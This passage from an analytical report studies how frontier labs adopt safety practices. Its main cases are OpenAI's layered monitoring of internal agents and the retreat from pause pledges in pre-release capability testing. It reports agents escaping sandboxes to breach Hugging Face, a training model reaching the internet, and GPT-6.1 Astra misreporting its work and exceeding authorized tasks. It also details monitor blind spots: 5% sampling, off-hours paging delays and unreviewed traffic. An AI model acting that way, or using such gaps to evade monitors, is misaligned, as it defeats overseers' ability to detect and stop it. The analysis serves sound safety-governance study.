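Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code and then examined the paused workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time it strengthened its research environments, tested them with its own attacks, and extended the monitors to more work. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to check its models' behavior and its safeguards.

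On 7 August, before it announced the pause, OpenAI said that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities. It said it was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and had paused work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face incident.

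In its 18 August post, OpenAI made this a rule for other models. It required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as Sol, another of its 2026 models. For Astra, the rule covered every use with tools. When the system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

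OpenAI said the monitors used about 20% as much computing power as the agents they reviewed, with large variations between workloads. The company said the whole security effort had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitors alone would have been hard to justify to a team with a deadline in June, but the company required them in August.

### The October system

OpenAI described the enlarged system on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and each examines fewer cases in more depth than the one before. The details below come from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI.

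Layer 0 consists of probes, which Google also uses for Gemini. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms, because a false alarm only sends the case to the next layer.

The probes may miss kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI has not seen before, and the company is still assessing how well they do. It therefore also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. If the probes always missed a certain kind of misbehavior and the next layer always recognized it, a single occurrence would have a 5% chance of being caught. After 60 occurrences, the chance that at least one had been caught would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The sample can reveal a blind spot in the probes over time, but it will rarely stop an individual case.

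Traffic from frontier reinforcement learning and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes directly to Layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. The traffic OpenAI worries about most therefore gets the more expensive review from the start. This appears to be a change from August, when OpenAI described a system that began with probes on every token.

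In Layer 1, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate a test. For frontier reinforcement learning and Codex, this check runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes because a persistent agent's turn can last a long time.

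If Layer 1 flags something, an investigating agent takes over in Layer 2. It can read the monitored agent's full history, find out what the evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. A security investigator looks for cases where someone may need to intervene, such as an agent that has left its environment, while an alignment investigator looks for behavior worth studying even if it is not an immediate danger.

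Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including Codex, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the agent's transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs and records of earlier incidents, before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person. On work that skips Layer 3, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

The highest-priority alerts usually reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging is on. False alarms have kept OpenAI from turning it on everywhere. Alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour, while those from other work can do so only during working hours. Paging is off for internal Codex traffic. In August, OpenAI relied on staff to pause the work after a critical alert. Some critical alerts now pause it automatically, and OpenAI is building a safeguard that will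 do so whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

A flag does not change the agent's reward, and the flagged sample stays in the training data. This follows from the rule against grading reasoning and lets training continue while the investigators work.

### A replay and a real case

To measure the improvement, OpenAI ran the new monitors on the recorded behavior of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. The company believes this would have given its staff time to stop the agents "well before our models were able to access external services", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

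OpenAI ran the replay itself, after the event, and nobody outside the company has published a validation of it. The people who built the monitors already knew what the agents had done, an advantage they will not have with the next incident. The replay also used recorded actions, so it could not test how agents react to being monitored.

The replay measures when an alert goes out, not when someone acts on it. Under the October arrangements, an evaluation pages people only during working hours. An alert like this one, sent just after staff left at 6 p.m., could wait 15 hours until 9 the next morning, about half of the 30-hour lead. Over a weekend it could wait 63 hours, about twice the lead. The July attack ran from a Saturday to a Monday. An automatic pause would remove this delay for the cases it covers, so the plan to extend automatic pauses matters at least as much as the speed of detection.

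The better evidence comes from September, when a model in a live training run reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that the team could therefore investigate while the run was still underway. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen containment and resumed on 1 October. This was a real event that the designers had not seen in advance, and the response took minutes, while the July discovery had taken about a week. But it happened in frontier training, the only kind of work for which people can be paged at any hour, so it does not show how well the weaker arrangements elsewhere work.

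METR and Redwood Research also tested the internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August, examining the version in use before the 21 July expansion, and published a summary in October. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone without review. Even in the area where the technique was oldest, coverage was apparently lower than intended, and this became public only through outside reviewers. OpenAI says it has repaired most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. METR first reported that all the repairs were complete, then corrected its notice on 29 October. The reviewers called the exercise a pilot, did not assess the later changes, and had to let OpenAI withhold confidential information.

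### From some workloads to nearly all

The table compares what OpenAI has said about its internal monitoring at three points.

| Kind of work | Before the July incident | 18 August | 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's coding agents | Covered, with gaps | Covered | All Codex traffic, but paging is off |
| Frontier reinforcement learning | A main focus of monitoring | Required for runs with tools, Sol or stronger | Every run, Astra or stronger; pages staff at any hour |
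| Evaluations with tools | Not all; none in the tests where the incident began | Required, Sol or stronger | Every evaluation, Astra or stronger; pages staff in working hours |
| Other uses of tools | Not all | Required for Astra | Every use, Astra or stronger |

The table's last column depends on which models OpenAI counts. BusinessToday reports that OpenAI monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. The Tribune and Diario TI report that full coverage applies to models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and that the monitors cover most workloads for other models OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. If GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to that second group, as seems likely, the company may not yet have fully met the requirement it set in August. OpenAI has published neither the exact share of workloads covered nor any detection rates. It says only that monitors based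 on Sol caught significantly more than those based on two sibling models, partly because it had tuned the instructions for Sol.

Customers get a more limited version of the monitoring. It covers tool use by models that have passed OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold, in one of the company's developer interfaces but not in another. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but it does not routinely pass cases to reviewers at OpenAI. Promises not to retain some customers' data also limit how much context it can use. OpenAI now monitors its own research agents more closely than the agents it sells, a reversal since July.

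OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents monitoring as one of four standard defenses from training to release, along with alignment, sandboxing and safeguards that block requests. It assigns close monitoring of behavior to the internal deployment stage. *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways the company measures alignment. Monitoring is harder to remove when it also supplies data for other decisions. For Astra-class models, the technique is close to Rogers's routinizing stage. For the rest, it is still at the clarifying stage, and OpenAI has not settled which work it covers or who must respond at night.

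### What the shock changed

OpenAI fits the pattern that Van de Ven found in hospitals, where shocks led to action after long preparation, though OpenAI's preparation was shorter. It had been running monitors for about nine months, had built a version that could interrupt a session, and had known since the spring that its agents sometimes ignored limits. Without this preparation, it probably could not have required monitoring for a whole class of models within a month of discovering the cause of the breach.

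OpenAI's two shocks in 2026 also allow a comparison that Van de Ven's three successful hospitals did not. The long-running model's misbehavior led to better monitoring of that model and of long sessions, but not to monitors in the cybersecurity evaluations. The Hugging Face incident led to a rule for every training run and evaluation with tools above a certain level of capability. The earlier failures stayed mostly within the company, and OpenAI could treat them as a fault in one product. The July incident had an outside victim, another company disclosed it publicly, and OpenAI did not know the cause for a week. Two events are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

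OpenAI faced other pressures besides the incident. It names Astra's possible cyber capabilities as a separate reason for the August changes, and the rule of 7 August applied only to Astra. thezvi quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him training had slowed because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". A news article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office reports calls in Congress for measures against AI risks after the recent incidents and discusses a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. By mid-August every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but OpenAI was the one that announced a pause in training.

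These pressures are hard to separate because they came within weeks of each other. The incident best explains why OpenAI extended the monitors to evaluations of models other than Astra, since evaluations had lacked them. Astra's capabilities explain the stricter rule for Astra, which might have come even without an incident.

The shock also freed resources. The Superalignment team never received its promised computing power, but in 2026 the company agreed to use a fifth as much computing power for monitoring as the monitored work itself used. That is much less in total than the team was promised, but it comes out of current research. It is easier to get resources to prevent a repeat of something that has just happened than to prevent something that may happen years later.

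### Who pushed for it before July

No public source identifies a champion for monitoring at OpenAI before the incident. The company lists itself as the author of its July and August posts. Jakub Pachocki and others at OpenAI advocate readable reasoning, which this kind of monitor depends on, but nothing published connects them with the decision to monitor coding agents or with a request to monitor evaluations.

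Somebody must have argued for the early system, since a single researcher does not control the budget needed to run a strong model at its highest reasoning effort over tens of millions of sessions. Whether anyone argued for wider coverage is less clear. An advocate may have asked for monitors in the cybersecurity evaluations and been refused because of the cost, or nobody may have asked because the tests were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's explanation, that it put monitors where it thought the risk was highest, is compatible with both. In the first case, OpenAI would have failed to find the resources, and in the second, it would have failed to notice the problem.

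After the July incident, advocates for monitoring faced much less indifference. Keeping that support may be harder once the memory of the incident fades, if the monitors still use a fifth as much computing power as the agents they monitor. OpenAI said in September that it was working on a framework to codify its safety practices for frontier training. It would like to bring those practices closer to the structured safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. A written monitoring requirement in that framework would keep the monitors running without anyone having to defend them at each budget review.

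## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

The leading labs have had written rules on testing for dangerous capabilities for several years, so this case shows how well such rules can keep a safeguard in place. The labs test each new flagship model before release and publish results in its system card, which makes the tests routine in Rogers's sense. But OpenAI has cut the time it gives testers, and Anthropic has withdrawn its pledge to stop work on models when its safeguards are inadequate.

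### Tests and thresholds

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could help someone do, or could do by itself, if its safeguards failed. For biological weapons, the simplest version is a set of questions that experts have already answered. A more realistic test is an uplift trial, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and researchers compare the results. Anthropic used uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also tested how well the model could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares 12 companies' policies.

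The companies use capability thresholds to decide how to act on these results. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's policy forbids releasing such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and the policy then requires safeguards even during development. In December 2025, METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development.

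A good score proves that a model can do something, but a bad score may only mean that the testers did not get its best performance. For example, if a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, a single attempt will usually fail, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Testers can also improve performance by letting the model reason at length, giving it better tools, or training it further on the task. All of this takes time, so a rushed test tends to make a model look safer than it is.

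### Days instead of months

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. An employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

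The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to assess new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

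Automation works well for tests that a program can score, since a lab can run thousands of them overnight, but it doesn't help much with experiments on people. Anthropic (2026) supported a large trial in a physical laboratory to test whether its models help with biological work, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so those tests no longer settle the question and reveal the least about biological risk.

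Anthropic also missed its own deadline, reporting in October 2024 in its public log of policy changes that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as making several attempts and keeping the best. The company judged the risk to be minimal and doubled the interval to six months, arguing that haste produced worse tests. That argument is reasonable and the delay was trivial, but the company loosened its schedule after missing a deadline in the policy's first year.

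Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, blames competition for much of this. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Adler, 2025), he argued that labs' safety practices are "absolutely not what they would choose if they didn't have competitors". A company that slows down cannot be sure its rivals will do the same, and it expects to lose both its lead and its influence. Adler calls this regretful racing, in which every company might prefer to go slower but none can make the others do so.

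### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic cited the same pressure when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote in the first version, from 2023, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement.

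Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one developer might not reduce overall risk. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

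Another reason is that the test results were inconclusive. Anthropic had expected that crossing a threshold would be a clear event, which it could use to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead it found what it calls a zone of ambiguity, where it can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. It turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work because of such ambiguous evidence would have had trouble convincing anyone else to follow.

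The later thresholds also required protections that Anthropic did not think it could build in time. These protections were generally understood to include defending the model's weights against theft by states. Anthropic cites the research organization RAND, which judges that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the later thresholds within two years.

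Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because concluding otherwise could have forced Anthropic into a damaging pause. He says he felt this pressure, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

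A severe penalty for a bad test result therefore gives the company a reason to doubt the result. Removing the penalty makes a bad result easier to report, but it also makes the result matter less. The table compares the two versions of the policy, drawing on Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the policy's current text.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short at a threshold | Pause development and release | No required pause; the company explains its decision in a Risk Report |
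| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at later thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Competitors lack similar safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts from a lower level and adds more if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Next threshold for AI research | Model can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work | Model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed |
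| Public assessment of risk | System cards and occasional reports | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |

Anthropic raised its threshold for AI research a long way. It explains doubling the speed of progress with an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Because the gains multiply, progress at twice that speed would be about 81-fold in a year (9 × 9). Under the old policy, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic also had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It no longer promises to make that case.

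Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of document. In the Risk Reports, it combines test results, safeguards and possible routes to harm into one judgment of the overall danger, and explains why it decided to proceed. In the Frontier Safety Roadmap, it lists public goals for safety work and will grade its own progress on them. Chris Painter, the policy director at METR, who reviewed an early draft, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because safety methods were not keeping pace with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

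### What the pledge had meant

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up, because the old policy already had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version widened the clause, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act.

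Karnofsky takes the clause as evidence that the company never bound itself to pause alone, but he admits that the policy gave a different impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. A third thought that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this, though he assumed there was some truth in it.

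Some critics also dispute the claim that a pause would have achieved nothing. A commenter on thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the thresholds were being triggered as planned, and that Anthropic should now warn the public and seek an agreement among labs. On this view, Anthropic cannot conclude that thresholds fail to create consensus, since it never made a public sacrifice when it reached one. Karnofsky expects that such a step would look like crying wolf while the evidence is ambiguous. Neither prediction has been tested, because no lab has paused on these grounds.

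thezvi, who follows the labs closely, concludes that Anthropic broke promises on which people had relied, and that this will make trust between labs and governments harder. He also thinks that it was right to admit the change early instead of abandoning the rule on the day it became inconvenient. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at the governance institute GovAI, reacted badly at first and then came to a more favorable view. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and invoked the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for understating the extra risk. They prefer open revision to either. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the new reports, and they suggest cheap promises that Anthropic could still have made, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before it releases highly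 capable models.

Dropping the pledge is a discontinuance, though Anthropic presents it as a replacement. The Roadmap replaces the pledge as a way to motivate staff, and the Risk Reports may well be a better way to inform the public, but nothing replaces the pledge as a commitment to stop. Under the new policy, according to Slashdot's summary of the TIME report, Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In April, after readers asked, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but it would have that freedom without a policy.

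### OpenAI gives up a release

Seven months later, OpenAI held back a model for safety reasons, though no public pledge clearly required it to. On 28 September 2026 it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

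The model was better in other ways. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said it was less prone to "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets hard. The two results may be related, since persistence had also led OpenAI's long-running model to push past its limits.

The tests in Anthropic's old pledge measured capabilities, or what a model could do, while those behind OpenAI's decision measured alignment, or how a model tends to behave. In December 2025, METR listed the risk categories in OpenAI's framework as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of them covers dishonesty toward users or going beyond instructions. Judging from that list, OpenAI applied a release standard that it had not written into its thresholds.

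The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, just before its annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5. In 2024 OpenAI had fitted testing to the launch date, but this time it postponed the launch because of the tests. The company planned to keep the base model and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. By November OpenAI was reporting test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the postponement may have been fairly short.

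OpenAI was also under unusual pressure after the Hugging Face attack and the company's September pause in training. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI for the same week, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have shelved the model under less pressure. OpenAI also hasn't published the scores that would have been good enough for release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will apply the same standard to the next model.

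### What could keep the tests in force

Anthropic's written rules have had considerable influence inside the company. Karnofsky recalls that after Anthropic published its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, colleagues who wanted to change a classifier often said they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone knowing that leadership had publicly declared a goal, and that fear of embarrassment and poor performance reviews can replace much of the threat of a pause. He calls this an open question, and the early evidence is thin. The two Roadmap goals Anthropic had met by April 2026 were to launch some research projects and to finish an internal report.

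Companies also adjust their internal rules to what they can manage. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders in general. The old wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Karnofsky considers it unrealistic to protect against expert employees with authorized access in the time available. He may be right, but Anthropic still changed the standard just as it had to meet it.

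Bad publicity seems to have had less effect than incidents. After the report on GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI shortened its testing periods. The July 2026 breach preceded a far stricter decision, though other pressures had also grown by then.

Outside evaluators could supply a check that does not depend on recent events. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs let third-party evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. OpenAI has since agreed to host the team from Apollo Research for four months, which is long enough to examine how OpenAI trained a model. Testers with a few days' access cannot do this. But OpenAI can decline to renew the agreement.

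Anthropic's written policy gives outsiders a narrower role. Version 3.0 requires an external review of a Risk Report only when the model is highly capable and the company has significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund call the capability requirement a very high bar. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewer. A third party also checks every year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. Williams and Freund criticize the company for assessing itself for most other purposes.

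Laws are harder for a company to revise. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A company under these rules cannot quietly stop testing. But it still chooses most of its own thresholds, and Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, which leaves it free to change the Responsible Scaling Policy.

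Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor could discover that a lab had skipped a test, or had rushed it in a week after committing to more time in its framework. But if the audit measures a lab only against its own framework, the auditor would have no grounds to object if the lab had rewritten the framework first, as Anthropic did in February.

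## Where the cases stalled and how far the pattern can be trusted

Inoculation prompting moved from small experiments to Anthropic's production training with no visible delay, while OpenAI's text watermark stalled for years. Comparing these cases requires a fixed rule for what counts as a delay, because companies rarely announce that a technique has stalled.

### Coding the cases

A technique's delay runs from when the company had a version that worked in its own tests to the first public sign that the technique had moved to a later stage. For a rule about training, the delay starts when the company first published the reason for the rule. Each technique appears under the stage where it was delayed longest.

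A champion counts as named if a public source identifies someone inside the company who led the work or argued for it, and as unnamed if a source reports such people without identifying them. Evidence is good if the company has described the delay or if outsiders with documents or access have confirmed it. It is fair if the public accounts leave out important dates or reasons, and poor if the entry is inferred from a lack of public statements. A question mark indicates a doubtful entry. Two of the eight cases have two rows each because the techniques or companies within them had different outcomes.

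| Case | Stage of longest delay | Approximate length | What ended it | Champion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind | Matching | 1 year? | Rejection after a test against probes | Named | Good |
| Probes, Google DeepMind | Redefining? | Under 1 year? | A design that handles long prompts | Named? | Fair |
| Text watermark, OpenAI | Matching | 3 years | European law | Named | Good |
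| Text watermark, Google | None found | – | – | None found | Fair |
| Weak-to-strong training, OpenAI | Matching | 3 years so far? | Nothing yet | Named | Poor |
| Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic | Redefining | 1 year | A cheaper design | Named | Good |
| Inoculation prompting, Anthropic | None found | – | – | Named? | Fair |
| Keeping graders away from reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic | Clarifying | 1 to 1.5 years? | OpenAI: a detector and a written standard; Anthropic: nothing found | OpenAI: named; Anthropic: none found | Good |
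| Monitoring of internal agents, OpenAI | Clarifying | 10 months | The Hugging Face incident | None found | Good |
| Dangerous-capability tests, OpenAI and Anthropic | Routinizing | No delay, but partial withdrawal after more than 2 years | – | Unnamed? | Good |

The longest delays came before the adoption decision. OpenAI's watermark stayed at the matching stage for about three years, and weak-to-strong training has apparently been there for as long. Delays after adoption lasted from several months to a year and a half.

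This pattern depends on a few judgments. Of the three techniques at the matching stage, only the watermark is a well-documented stall, because Google DeepMind rejected autoencoders for monitoring and OpenAI has not said what became of weak-to-strong training. If Scott Aaronson is right that OpenAI's leaders decided against the watermark, it too was a rejection, which a law later reversed, and the table contains no well-documented stall at matching.

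Where a case stalled also depends on when the clock starts. The rule counts delays only after a technique exists, so a long delay can never appear at agenda-setting. If the clock started when a company recorded its need, the stall for Constitutional Classifiers would move to agenda-setting, because Anthropic recorded the need in its 2023 policy and published its paper on the classifiers in January 2025.

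There are also very few cases. Three of the ten rows are at the matching stage. Even if the rows were a random sample of safety techniques, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share at that stage would run from 7% to 65%. They are not a random sample, because the table could include only cases with enough public information.

### Buying a technology and using it

Outside AI, organizations often have a technology long before they use it. Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which help developers design and produce programs, are a well-studied example. For *Promise and problems*, Howard and Rai (1993) sent a survey to 2,740 information systems departments in the United States and found that companies had bought the tools very widely but everyday use was rare.

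*The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (Fichman and Kemerer, 1999) defines an assimilation gap as the difference, over time, between the number of firms that have acquired a technology and the number that have deployed it. If 60 of 100 firms have bought a tool and 15 use it (invented figures), the gap is 45 firms, and a forecaster who looks only at sales will wrongly expect the tool to become standard. The study found a very pronounced gap for CASE tools and more moderate gaps for relational databases and fourth-generation programming languages.

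They name two features that make a large gap more likely. The first is increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes more valuable as more organizations use it. The second is a knowledge barrier, where an organization has to learn a lot before it can use what it has bought.

Text watermarking has the first feature, since one company's watermark does little if users can switch to a rival that doesn't watermark its text. Knowledge barriers probably matter less at frontier labs, which invent many of the techniques they use, though Google still had to work out how to make probes work on very long prompts.

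Under Fichman and Kemerer's definition, which E. Burton Swanson quotes in a comparison of research on assimilation, the assimilation gap can be measured between any two events in the process. For a lab, these could be a successful paper and use in production. Counting papers would then overstate adoption, as counting sales does. A gap can also open inside a single company, as with the coding-agent traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor but may have missed. But the original measure compares many firms, and three labs are too few to plot a curve.

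### Whether staff think it matters

Klein and Sorra's *The challenge of innovation implementation* (1996) offers an explanation for such gaps. In their model, how well and how consistently employees use an innovation depends on how well it fits the users' values and on the organization's climate for implementing it, which Klein and Knight define as employees' shared perception of how important implementation is. Where the climate is strong, employees treat the innovation as a priority instead of a distraction from their "real work". Climate significantly predicted use in a study of a planning system in 39 factories and in another of computers in science teaching at 69 schools.

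The accidental grading of Claude's reasoning could be a case of weak climate. Redwood Research suspects that nobody at Anthropic had the job of checking every training environment. If that is right, the company had adopted a rule without making anyone feel that following it was part of their work. But Holden Karnofsky recalls that colleagues expected to have to publicly explain any change to the classifiers, which suggests a strong climate.

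Neither example is good evidence, because climate is what employees perceive, and researchers measure it by asking them. Nobody has published such a survey of a frontier lab's staff on a safety technique, so outsiders can hardly observe the factor that Klein and Sorra consider central.

Klein and Knight also list reasons why implementation is hard, and several fit the AI cases. New technology often works badly, as Anthropic's overly strict prototype classifiers did. Implementation slows an organization down at first, as OpenAI found when it extended its monitors and tightened security after July. Managers who insist on keeping up short-term output leave employees less time to learn the new practice.

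They add that no single policy or practice seems to be essential, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This is a reason to be careful about attributing a stall to the lack of one thing, such as a champion or a budget.

### A nine-point scale

A finer measure of progress than the one in the table already exists, in the hospital study that Legal Evolution summarizes. Meyer and Goes (1988), in *Organizational Assimilation of Innovations*, scored all 300 pairings of 12 technologies, such as CT scanners, with 25 hospitals by how far the technology had got:

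| Score | What had happened at the hospital |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Staff knew of the technology, considered it for their hospital, then discussed it with colleagues |
| 4 | Someone formally proposed buying it |
| 5 | It passed a medical and financial evaluation |
| 6 | It passed a political and strategic evaluation |
| 7 | The hospital bought it and was trying it out |
| 8 | Staff accepted it and used it often |
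| 9 | The hospital expanded it, upgraded it or bought a newer model |

Scores 5 and 6 separate two judgments that Rogers combines in the matching stage. By 2024, OpenAI's watermark had passed the equivalent of the first but not the second. Autoencoders failed the first. Both techniques stopped at matching, but only the watermark could have advanced without technical improvement.

To describe how AI labs adopt safety techniques, the scale would also have to record when a company moves backwards. Meyer and Goes recorded the highest point that each technology reached, which suits equipment a hospital has paid for. By that rule, Anthropic's capability thresholds would keep their score after the company withdrew its promise to pause.

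The hospital scores are much better supported than the table of AI cases. The researchers interviewed more than 350 doctors, administrators, board members and nurses. Two raters scored each combination separately and, when they disagreed, returned to the interviews or to the people interviewed. They checked the high scores against state records. The AI cases rely only on published documents and had no second rater.

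Meyer and Goes explained 59% of the variation in scores, mostly through the technology's features. Legal Evolution's summary lists the chief executive's support among the organizational factors that explained 11%. The paper puts that support in a separate group of variables, which describe the relationship between a particular technology and a particular hospital and add another 11 percentage points. A chief executive's education and years in the job made almost no difference, but using their influence to support a specific technology did.

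The researchers also used the same data to study which hospitals adopted the most technologies overall. This time the hospitals' surroundings, structure and leaders explained 74% of the differences, although the estimate is rough because there were only 25 hospitals. Why an organization is innovative in general is therefore a separate question from why it adopts a particular innovation. The AI cases bear on the second question. They can't be used to rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by how innovative they are, because the table includes only a few techniques for each company and the number of others each considered is unknown.

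A high score also does not prove that a hospital needed the technology. When regulators announced that only six of the 25 hospitals could buy a CT scanner, the scanner became a symbol of modern medicine, and within four years 14 had one. Labs may also adopt safeguards partly because customers and governments expect them, so a safeguard that appears in every system card may be routine for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

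### Loops, skips and reversals

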